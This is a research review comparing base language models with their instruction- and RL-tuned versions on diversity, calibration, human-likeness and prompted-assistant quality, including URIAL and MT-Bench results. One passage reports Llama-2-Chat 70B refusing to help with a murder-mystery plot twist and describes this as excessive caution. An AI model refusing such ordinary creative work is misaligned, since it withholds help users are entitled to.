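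A tuned model can repeat itself more than its base model and still give a user more distinct, usable answers in the same number of attempts. For example, a base model might give two valid answers in ten tries, both different, while its tuned version gives nine valid answers that include five different ones. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) found that when only valid outputs counted, post-trained models had more semantic variety per set of attempts than base models, and models tuned by reinforcement learning had more than those with SFT alone. Among the valid outputs, preference-tuned models generally produced more duplicates than SFT models.

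Removing mistakes cannot explain all the variety lost in RLVR. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different final answers that models gave to mathematics questions during training, and found that the number fell even on questions the models had not solved. All the answers to those questions were wrong before and after the fall, so the models had begun to repeat the same errors rather than replace them with correct answers.

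For mathematics, the number of ways a model solves a problem may matter more than the variety of its text. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 17 people with engineering-related degrees to judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Word-based and embedding distances often did not match these judgments. A reworded solution could measure as further from the original than a solution that used a different method. Lee and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.2 group solutions by approach, and its groupings matched the human labels in 85% of cases.

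Sixteen correct solutions from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model used an average of 2.30 different approaches, compared with 1.79 after RLVR with GRPO. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average fell from 1.96 to 1.76. Another training method, DIVER, which adds a reward for varied text, made the wording more varied but reduced the number of approaches further, to about 1.52 for both models. These results are for RLVR and were measured on problems chosen because they have several solutions, so the size of the fall may not carry over to RLHF.

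Variety among samples also has practical value. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the Olmo 3 base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points from 93%. The Think model had little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is fairer. On algebra problems, the Think model without its reasoning and an RL-Zero model were both right about 49% of the time on the first try. Taking the most common answer added 7 points for the Think model and 15 for the RL-Zero model, whose correct answers were about twice as varied.

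### Answer length and sampling temperature

Tuned models usually write longer answers, which affects most of these measures. On the controversial questions that Lake and colleagues used, the base model's responses averaged 37 words and the chat model's averaged 412. Long texts on one subject share more common words, so word overlap tends to rise with length. Length doesn't fully explain the overlap, because GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 98 words on the same questions and its responses still overlapped more than the chat model's (0.45 against 0.36). Length also affects the branching factor, which is averaged over all the tokens in a response. Later tokens are usually more predictable, so a longer response tends to have a lower value. Comparing the models at the same token positions avoids this problem.

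Karouzos and colleagues checked whether length could account for their results by comparing tasks. Answers to GSM8K and TruthfulQA had almost the same average length, 137 and 142 words, but very different embedding distances, 0.13 and 0.26, so length does not determine variety across tasks. But because these figures average all 13 models together, a tuned model's longer answers to the *same* question could still account for part of the fall in variety.

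Sampling temperature can make the gap in variety between base and tuned models look larger or smaller. Suppose a base model chooses evenly between two one-token answers and its tuned version prefers one of them by 90% to 10%. At a temperature of 1, two samples differ 50% of the time for the base model and 18% for the tuned model. At 0.6, the base model's figure is still 50%, but the tuned model's falls to about 5%. A low temperature can also hide a difference if most of the base model's variety comes from many unlikely tokens, because it removes much of that variety but hardly changes a tuned model that rarely uses such tokens.

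The second effect may explain why Yang and colleagues found little difference between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and its tuned version on science and engineering questions. At a temperature of 0.6, with worked examples in the prompt, the base model had a branching factor of 1.31 and the tuned version 1.28. At a temperature of 1, they usually found two- to fivefold differences. The worked examples may also have reduced the gap.

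Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. At the recommended settings, the base model's average embedding distance rose from 0.32 to 0.37. The main comparison therefore slightly understated the base model's variety, but the difference is small beside the 62% loss from SFT. They did not report the same test for the tuned models, which might also have been more varied at a higher temperature. But Kirk and colleagues found a substantial loss from RLHF at a temperature of 1, so low temperatures can't be the only cause.

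Base models also lose more accuracy when the sampling settings are changed to increase variety. When Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and removed the top-p limit, the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on the science and engineering questions fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while the tuned version's fell from 78.5% to 75.9%. The contrast was weaker among the smaller Llama 3.1 models, where accuracy fell from 54.0% to 37.0% for the base model and from 63.0% to 50.5% for the tuned one. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a steep general trade-off within a single model, in which a higher temperature increases variety but lowers quality. A fair comparison would therefore vary the temperature of both models and measure how varied their responses are at the same level of quality.

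## Comparing both models with human answers and with true frequencies

Repeated samples show how much tuning narrows a model's responses, but not whether the base model or the tuned one has the right amount of variety. For some questions, researchers can measure which model comes closer to an outside standard, such as people's recorded choices in psychology experiments, poll results on how many people hold each opinion, or the known odds of a random number generator.

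Human answers are a good standard for a model that simulates people but a poor one for an assistant. If 40% of people get a puzzle wrong, a model that simulates them should also get it wrong 40% of the time, while an assistant should always get it right. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, want simulated patients for training psychiatrists and simulated citizens for anticipating reactions to a policy. A model that never made human mistakes would be unsuitable for either. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, also point out that a model could match the opinions of some groups only by repeating racist views, and that it cannot match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. A finding that tuning makes a model less human-like therefore does not mean it is a worse assistant.

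### Predicting choices in experiments

Binz and colleagues collected Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of behavioural experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. The experiments include gambling tasks, economic games, moral dilemmas and memory tests. In one, participants see strings such as "seaplane" and "westscheme" and press one key for real words and another for invented ones. The researchers gave each model the transcript up to a response and recorded the probability it gave to the participant's response. A model's score is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so lower is better. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model scored best, at 1.557, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 21%.

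Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model beat its tuned version in almost every comparison. Binz and colleagues express the gap as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. The gap averaged 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models with added training on images. These gaps are consistent but small, since by convention even 0.2 is a small effect. The comparison does not isolate the effect of RLHF.

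The gap between base and instruction-tuned models grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations, so a wider gap does not necessarily mean newer tuned models predict people worse than older ones.

Tuned models may get worse likelihood scores partly because they are overconfident. If people choose option A 70% of the time, a model that gives A a probability of 70% scores 0.61 (lower is better), while one that gives it 99% scores 1.39, even though both rank A first. But overconfidence alone would not change which option a model ranks first, so tuned models would still predict people's choices as accurately as base models. Binz and colleagues found that tuned models were less accurate in experiments with a fixed set of options. Tuning therefore also changes which response the model ranks first, though the test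 does not show how much of the gap in likelihood scores comes from overconfidence.

Prompting did not remove the gap. The main results use plain transcripts, which worked better even for the tuned models than their own chat format. Binz and colleagues also put an interview before the transcript, giving the participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire scores. This changed the scores of base and tuned models by a *d* of at most 0.02 in either direction. The effect of extra training depends on its goal, and training on human choices brings a model closer to people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller version of the dataset, predicted people better on new tasks, with an average *d* of 0.28.

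### When tuned models predict people better

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, found that whether a base model or its tuned version better predicts human decisions depends on the situation. They compared 120 base models with their tuned versions on 10,050 decisions that people made in repeated games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and cooperation. For each pair, they checked which model's probabilities for a choice such as "accept" correlated better with what people did. The base model's probabilities correlated better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Many of these comparisons reuse the same human decisions and closely related models, so they amount to far fewer than 235 independent tests.

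Tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons on games played only once and 62 of 90 on choices between lotteries. Within bargaining games, tuned models won 61 of 93 comparisons for the first round, but base models won 82 of 86 for later rounds, when people could respond to how the other player had treated them.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning moves predictions toward how people ought to act. In the one-off games, they compared the models' predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for the tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, so a model that leans toward it predicts people well in these games, but it predicts them badly when they retaliate, bluff or return favours.

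This seems to conflict with the finding that base models did better in every domain of Psych-201, including risky choices. The measures may explain part of the difference. A tuned model that correctly ranks lotteries by popularity but is far too confident about each can have a good correlation and a poor likelihood. Many experiments in Psych-201 also have long sequences of choices, which makes them more like the repeated games.

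Changing the prompt made little difference to the results for repeated games. Base models won by about five to one when both models received plain text, and again when both received the tuned model's chat format. Across ten prompt wordings, including a request to predict what a human would do, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. The models could not be compared on four other prompts, mostly because base models rarely produced a usable choice without a structured format to complete.

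### Matching the spread of opinion

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center asked Americans. They recorded the probabilities that nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs gave to the options and compared these with the share of people who chose each one. A score of 1 means a perfect match. The score reflects the order of the options, so answering "a fair amount" when people said "a great deal" lowers the score less than answering "not at all".

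Each of 60 demographic groups represented the US public better than any of the models did, and OpenAI's tuned models were generally worse than its base models. The base model davinci scored 0.79 for how well it represented political moderates, while the tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.71. The tuned model typically gave one option a probability above 99%, and its answers resembled the most common views of liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. For example, it approved of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. Telling the models to answer as a member of a particular group brought most of them somewhat closer to that group, but they still represented some groups better than others.

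A newer comparison by Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, separates two tasks. In one, the model answers as a survey participant many times, and the researchers count the answers. In the other, it states what percentage of people would choose each option. They used 59 Pew questions about economics and repeated each test for the general public and six groups, such as Republicans and people with high incomes. The table gives the average total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the human one:

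| Model | Base, sampled answers | Tuned, sampled answers | Base, stated percentages | Tuned, stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3, 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models' sampled answers were closer to people's than the tuned models' were in every case, but still not very close. Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.271, about the same as the base models. The base models did clearly better than equal shares on a measure that considers the order of the options, so their errors tended to fall on neighbouring answers. The tuned models did worse than equal shares, even though the researchers sampled them at a temperature of 1.5 to increase variety.

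Base models also shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. This exaggeration fits the earlier finding that a tuned model can caricature a group.

A different prompt greatly changed the result. When Grief-Albert and colleagues asked for percentages, the two larger tuned models gave more accurate answers than their base models. Those percentages were also far more accurate than the proportions in the tuned models' own sampled answers. Tuning had therefore not erased the models' information about public opinion, but the proportions of their sampled answers did not reflect it.

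In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of simulated human responses, base models are generally more accurate on questions that divide people, while instruction-tuned models are generally more accurate on questions where people largely agree. A model that nearly always gives one answer will do well if nearly everyone shares that answer. A model's average score over many questions therefore depends partly on how controversial the questions are.

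### Grammar and vocabulary

*Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) summarises a study, *Do LLMs write like humans?*, that gave models 500 words of a human text, had them write the next 500, and counted 66 linguistic features. Llama base models were closer to human writing than their tuned versions. Instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, such as "smiling at the crowd", two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations, such as "development" for "develop", 1.5 to 2 times as often.

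Pretraining teaches models to continue passages, so this task favours base models. But instructions to write like a person may not help tuned models much. The same summary describes a test in which 12 models were told to imitate particular writers, with disappointing results. Sampling settings can matter more than instructions. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also found that a Llama base model was closest to human English overall. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo, when used to continue text, did very well at a temperature of 1 and very badly at 0.

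The tuned model is sometimes closer to human replies than the base model is. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measured how much replies in a conversation resemble the previous turn. All the models' replies resembled it more than human replies did. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model reused more words from the previous turn than the tuned version did, but the tuned version stayed closer to that turn's meaning.

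### Confidence and accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability should be correct. Unlike human-likeness, calibration is useful in an assistant, because people can use the model's confidence to decide when to check an answer.

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report compared the model's calibration before and after post-training. It is the usual source for the claim that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that instruction tuning and RLHF make them less so, even when accuracy improves. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) repeats the claim. In such tests, the model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the letter it chooses.

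Written answers need another method, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1 and grouped them by meaning. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence and checked how often that group's answer was correct. They ran more than 650 such tests on mathematics and factual questions, always with five examples in the prompt. Base models that answered in a word or a sentence were almost always well calibrated, including those with fewer than a billion parameters. Many tuned models were overconfident.

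They argue that pretraining rewards calibrated probabilities. If a model gave its top answers a probability of 70% but was right only 60% of the time, lowering that figure to 60% would reduce its average loss. Pretraining should already have made such a simple correction. Training on a reward for correct answers instead favours putting all the probability on one answer, even when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a question has two plausible answers, and the model's evidence gives the first a 70% chance of being right and the second 30%. A model that samples them in those proportions is right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always gives the first is right 70% of the time.

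The explanation also requires the model to have an estimate, before it starts writing, of how likely it is to reach each answer. This is hard if it has to work through a problem first. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning made base models poorly calibrated on mathematics. On school problems they were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but made up far less than 100% of the samples. None of the three answer styles made tuned models reliably calibrated.

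Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to separate the effects of the training stages. The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, while the version trained with DPO after SFT was much worse. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 through SFT, DPO and RLVR and found that its probabilities became more concentrated at every stage. In its tests of Mistral and Llama models, DPO and RLVR greatly increased the number of confident errors, by up to 13.7 times.

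SFT does less harm in most of these comparisons, and can undo some of the harm already done. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took one Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it on the same tasks with SFT, DPO or GRPO. Only SFT restored good calibration, with an average gap of 3.4 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) also found that GRPO left the model overconfident, although it improved accuracy more than SFT did.

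However, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that SFT on general instruction data can significantly damage calibration on exam questions. The results probably disagree partly because the Qwen3 model was trained on the same kinds of task it was tested on, while general instruction data differ considerably from exam questions. Chat formatting also contributes. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when a user supplies it.

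### Random numbers, games and poems

Some tasks have a correct distribution of answers instead of a single correct answer. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked Llama 3.1 models for a random integer from 0 to 10. The base model's answers were fairly evenly spread, though 7 was the most common. Four tuned versions chose 7 much more often, and Meta's own version chose it most of the time.

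When asked for ten random integers in a row, the tuned models spread their answers more evenly, but mostly by avoiding repeats. Only about one in 650 truly random sequences of this kind has no repeats, and they usually have about three. The base model also produced three repeats most often, while every tuned version most often produced none.

Predictability has a cost in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors, and a hiding game with seven places to hide, against a program that could see the probability of each move and choose the best reply. The scores for the 70-billion-parameter models are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost:

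| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hiding game |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random | 0 | 71.4 |
| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

In the Tülu models, SFT and DPO account for nearly all of the decline, and RLVR adds little. West and Potts used one basic wording for each task, so their results do not show whether a better prompt would help. For the single integers, they raised the temperature of the smaller tuned models until the models' token probabilities were at least as spread out as the base model's. The numbers were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, because much of the extra probability went to text that was not a valid answer.

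In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) specified the odds in the prompt, for example 70% for A and 30% for B, and sampled 200 answers. Across five sets of odds, the average total variation distance from these odds was 0.19 to 0.20 for three base models and 0.34 to 0.54 for their tuned versions. All three base models still did badly on two of the five sets. One of the tuned models, a version of Mistral, had no RLHF, so RLHF is not necessary for the effect. In OLMo 2, the distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after RLVR. Training a Qwen base model further on code, without instructions, did not increase the distance. None of the prompts tested made GPT-4o sample properly one answer at a time, though it could describe the right distribution when asked.

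Poetry has no true frequencies, so West and Potts had human judges compare four-line poems by the 70-billion-parameter base model and two tuned versions, in contests on coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. The base model wrote the most original poem in all four contests and the most pleasant in none. When judges chose the poem they preferred, one of the base model's poems won one contest, but its poems typically ranked near the bottom. Judges' preferences had a correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality, which suggests why training on human preferences might reduce originality. The test was small, with five poems per model in each contest.

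## Prompting a base model and scoring the quality of its answers

A good answer needn't resemble what most people would write, so researchers usually compare assistants by quality. They give a base model a prompt that makes it act as an assistant, and have people or a stronger language model judge its answers against those of a tuned model. Equal scores would show only equal quality, the weakest of the three standards of success. Early results suggested that a prompt with three examples could achieve this. Later tests, with better tuned models and follow-up questions, found a clear gap.

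### Early prompted assistants

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, turned base models into assistants with a prompt of about 4,600 words. It contained 14 invented conversations in which the assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. Two Anthropic researchers on the team wrote the prompt quickly, before the team had designed any tests. The team then tried it on models with between 13 million and 52 billion parameters.

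One test checked whether a model scored the better response higher in each of about 200 pairs. The prompt improved accuracy and made it rise faster with model size. None of the prompt's 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a harmful request, but the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour. On programming problems, the prompt made the smaller models worse and the two largest ones better.

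These results show that a prompt can improve a base model's answers considerably. The experiments included no RLHF model, so they don't show how close prompting comes to RLHF. Askell and colleagues also expected prompting to have limits. A prompted model may imitate the honest people in its training data without being honest about itself. For example, it may imply that it can book a flight.

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT directly with a prompted GPT-3 a few months later. Two of them competed to find the best prompt for GPT-3. Each experimented for an hour and submitted two prompts, and they chose the prompt whose answers scored highest on a reward model. This was the same kind of score that InstructGPT was trained to maximise. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT's answers, even when it had 1.3 billion parameters and the prompted GPT-3 had 175 billion.

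The search covered only four candidate prompts, so a better prompt might have narrowed the gap. The test requests also came from customers who were using earlier InstructGPT models, which probably favoured the tuned models. When Ouyang and colleagues repeated the test with requests that customers had written for GPT-3, the results hardly changed, but they left out the prompted version of GPT-3.

### What the URIAL prompt contains

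*In-Context Alignment* (2023) chose new examples for every question. It searched 9,716 requests, each paired with an answer from GPT-3.5 Turbo, for those most similar to the user's, and put up to 3,000 tokens of them before the question. Lin and colleagues then asked whether a fixed prompt could do as well. Their URIAL prompt has 1,011 tokens and three parts:

- *A layout.* Headings mark each query and each answer, and quotation marks of the kind programmers use for code show where each begins and ends.
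- *Rules.* A short passage, adapted from the system prompt of Llama-2-Chat, describes a helpful, respectful and honest assistant that gives detailed, well-structured answers and may decline some requests.
- *Three examples.* One user asks how to torture a friend who stole some money, another how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights, and a third for common types of renewable energy.

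The answers to the second and third questions begin with a greeting, give a numbered list of topics, each with an explanation, and end with a summary and an offer of further help. The answer to the first question expresses sympathy for the user, declines to help with the torture and suggests talking to someone or going to the authorities.

Lin and colleagues based this style on answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which they describe as better structured, more engaging and more polite than ordinary examples. URIAL therefore gives the base model some of the results of other models' RLHF. It can show that a thousand tokens are enough to convey a style people like, but it can't show that a base model would produce that style without help.

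Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding for every model. For base models they added a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, making the text less likely to get stuck in a loop.

### URIAL's scores

To test URIAL, Lin and colleagues assembled 1,000 requests from existing datasets. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful requests for safety, all from 1 to 5. In the first row below, the base model received only the headings and the question:

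| Model | Helpful | Clear | Factual | Deep | Engaging | Safe | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no examples | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.16 | 3.88 | 4.65 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B, URIAL | 4.57 | 4.89 | 4.50 | 4.18 | 4.74 | 4.92 | 4.63 |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 4.36 | 4.87 | 4.29 | 3.89 | 4.47 | 4.75 | 4.44 |
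| Llama 2 70B, URIAL | 4.72 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.30 | 4.85 | 4.96 | 4.74 |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 4.67 |

With URIAL, the Mistral base model scored higher than its tuned version on every quality, and the larger Llama 2 base model scored higher than its tuned version on everything except safety. The smaller Llama 2 base model fell short of its tuned version mainly on safety. On the other five qualities, it averaged 4.34 and the tuned version averaged 4.36.

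The style of the examples mattered more than their relevance. Plain examples raised the smaller Llama 2 model's average to only 3.18, and examples retrieved for their similarity to each question raised it to 3.72. A different set of three restyled examples gave Mistral a score of 4.64, nearly identical to its score with the original set. Using eight restyled examples instead of three raised the smaller Llama 2 model's safety score to 4.97 but lowered its helpfulness score to 4.08.

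Human judges also compared answers to 100 of the requests. They preferred Mistral with URIAL in 20% of cases and the tuned version in 9%, and called the remaining 71% ties. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the figures were 17%, 8% and 75%. This is good evidence that the answers were of similar quality in late 2023, but of the two tuned models, only Llama 2 was trained with RLHF.

Part of URIAL's advantage over Llama-2-Chat 70B may also come from the chat model's excessive caution, which better tuning or a different system prompt could remove. Lin and colleagues ran the tuned models with the system prompts their developers recommended, which they acknowledge can make a model put safety first. When a user asked for a creative twist for a murder mystery, Llama-2-Chat 70B refused on the grounds that murder mysteries may cause harm, while the prompted base model gave ten suggestions.

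### A test with follow-up questions

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on more models with MT-Bench. This benchmark has 80 questions in eight categories. Each question has a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores every answer from 1 to 10. Only 8% of the requests in Lin and colleagues' test came from MT-Bench. OpenAI gave Zhao and colleagues access to GPT-4-Base, the pretrained version of GPT-4.

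| Model | URIAL, first turn | Tuned, first turn | URIAL, second turn | Tuned, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 8.28 | 8.78 | 7.14 | 8.25 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

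Averaged over both turns, GPT-4-Base with URIAL scored 6.50, compared with 8.99 for GPT-4, and Llama 3 70B with URIAL scored 6.40, compared with 8.74 for its tuned version. The prompted base model outscored its tuned version only on the first turn, and only with Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral, both of which Lin and colleagues had used.

In the newer pairs, the gap seems to have grown because tuning improved. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the base model's first-turn score with URIAL rose by 0.10, while the tuned model's score rose by 1.59. The earlier finding that a prompt could match tuning therefore depended partly on which tuned models were available in 2023. Zhao and colleagues suggest that URIAL's examples may also suit the models that Lin and colleagues developed them on.

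The second-turn gaps are much larger, at 3.99 points for GPT-4 and 3.42 for Llama 3 70B. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to URIAL containing only single exchanges, which give the base model no example of how to continue a conversation. Lin and colleagues had concluded from a sample conversation about a Bloody Mary that URIAL could handle several turns. In that conversation, the prompted model stays on the subject but repeats "Hello!", the greeting used in URIAL's examples, in its second and fourth answers.

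The prompt itself causes part of this problem. Zhao and colleagues put URIAL, which contains three single-turn exchanges, before questions to the tuned version of Mistral 7B v0.2. The model's first-turn score fell from 7.92 to 7.58, and its second-turn score fell from 7.18 to 6.48.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o add a follow-up question and answer to each example, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. With three more two-turn examples, placed under a heading that separated them from the single exchanges, the score reached 6.71, which closed about 58% of the gap to the tuned model. The same prompt closed about 46% of the gap for Mistral 7B v0.2. Adding six two-turn examples worked no better than adding three.

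The gaps also vary by subject, but without a consistent pattern. For Llama 3 70B, the largest gaps were in mathematics, extracting information from a text, and coding, each about 3.5 points. That fits the idea that prompts convey style more easily than skill. For GPT-4, however, the gap was smallest in mathematics (5.98 against 6.80) and largest in the humanities (5.93 against 9.95). Each category has only ten questions, so individual figures are not very reliable.

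### How much the decoding settings contribute

MT-Bench normally sets the temperature according to the type of question and uses no repetition penalty. Zhao and colleagues instead used URIAL's settings, which were greedy decoding and a repetition penalty of 1.15, the value in URIAL's public code. With these settings and no rules or examples, the Mistral 7B v0.2 base model scored 6.61 on the first turn. Adding URIAL's prompt raised its score to 7.00, while the tuned version scored 8.06. The prompt therefore closed only about a quarter of the gap that remained once the base model had suitable settings.

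Changing the temperature had a large effect on the unprompted base model's scores and hardly any on the tuned model's. The base model prompted with URIAL scored similarly at almost all settings but clearly lower at a temperature of 1 with no top-p limit, which means sampling from the model's full output distribution. Zhao and colleagues suggest that with these settings the model sometimes picks very unlikely tokens, which lower the quality of the text.

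This matters for the superficial alignment hypothesis because a high score with greedy decoding shows that a model gives a good answer when it picks the most likely token at each step, not that most of its probability is on good answers. A tuned model that scores well at every temperature has a better distribution than a base model that scores well only with greedy decoding, but a comparison at temperature zero can't show the difference.

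Results on another benchmark suggest that the unprompted model's score of 6.61 overstates the quality of its answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4 Turbo's, and corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. With the same decoding settings, the Mistral 7B v0.2 and Llama 3.1 8B base models each won about 3% of these comparisons without examples, and 8.2% and 7.3% respectively with URIAL. An acceptable answer can score close to a good one on a ten-point scale and still usually lose to it in a direct comparison.

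### What the examples convey

To find out which parts of URIAL matter, Zhao and colleagues tested every subset of the three examples on Mistral 7B v0.2, with and without the rules. The rules made no clear difference. Each additional example tended to raise the first-turn score and lower the second-turn score.

But MT-Bench has no harmful requests, so it can't show whether the rules make a model safer. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that they do for large models. With the rules and only the renewable energy example, Llama 2 70B scored 4.88 for safety, up from 1.50 with neither, although the prompt contained no refusals. The smaller Llama 2 model seems to need more help. With the rules alone, it scored only 2.24 for safety in *RIDE* (Hua, Qu and colleagues, 2025).

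Zhao and colleagues also changed how the questions and answers in the prompt were matched. First-turn scores with the three URIAL examples were:

| Content of the prompt | Mistral 7B v0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions only | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers only | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Wrong answers from the same category | 6.24 | 6.26 |
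| Wrong answers from other categories | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers without questions worked almost as well as complete pairs, so the prompt helps mainly by showing the model what a good answer looks like. But the model also learns how the answers relate to the questions if the prompt contains both. Mismatched pairs gave worse results than no examples, except that wrong answers from the same category barely changed Llama 3.1 8B's score. With six examples, pairing each answer with the next question lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 2.13 on a scale that starts at 1.

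In earlier work on classification, by contrast, random labels in the examples did little harm. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, and even wrong labels show what is on the list. An open-ended request has no such list, so the model depends more on the examples to predict what kind of text should follow.

### Adding and selecting examples

URIAL has only three examples, and the models Zhao and colleagues studied could take many more. The researchers added examples drawn at random from SkillMix, a set of 4,000 requests and answers that GPT-4 Turbo had helped to generate. First-turn scores rose until the prompt had about 10 to 30 examples, then levelled off. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fell slightly after 100 examples. Second-turn scores declined as the number of examples grew, ending below those of the unprompted base models.

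More examples help at first, but they don't close the gap between base and tuned models. This differs from Lin and colleagues' finding that eight examples were no better overall than three. Zhao and colleagues conjecture that a model learns the style of the responses from a few examples and can extract little else from the rest. In tasks such as translation, however, hundreds of examples can keep improving the results.

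Choosing examples carefully raised scores more, with fewer examples. Zhao and colleagues started with the three URIAL examples, tried each of 100 SkillMix examples as a fourth, and kept the best. They then repeated the search for a fifth and a sixth. The fourth example raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, and the next two raised it to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned model. For Mistral 7B v0.2, the fourth example raised the score from 7.00 to 7.52, but the next two didn't help.

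These gains probably overstate the improvement, because the search picked the examples that did best on the MT-Bench questions. The search used a different judge, GPT-4 Turbo, but the same questions. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the selected examples raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate only from 7.3% to between 8.2% and 8.6%, and two of the three prompts for Mistral did worse than URIAL. With ten random SkillMix examples, both models had win rates of about 15%. So a prompt that is nearly the best on one benchmark can be far from the best on another.

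Examples that work well for one model may not suit another. When Zhao and colleagues tried examples selected for Mistral on a Llama 2 model and on Mixtral, some combinations did better than URIAL and others did worse. No one has found a single prompt that gets the best answers from every base model, so a low score may only mean that the researchers used the wrong prompt.

### Fine-tuning on the same examples

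An official tuned model differs from a prompted base model in two ways, since its weights have changed and it has learned from far more data. To separate the effects of these differences, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the base models on SkillMix examples like those they had put in the prompt. They used supervised fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't involve RLHF.

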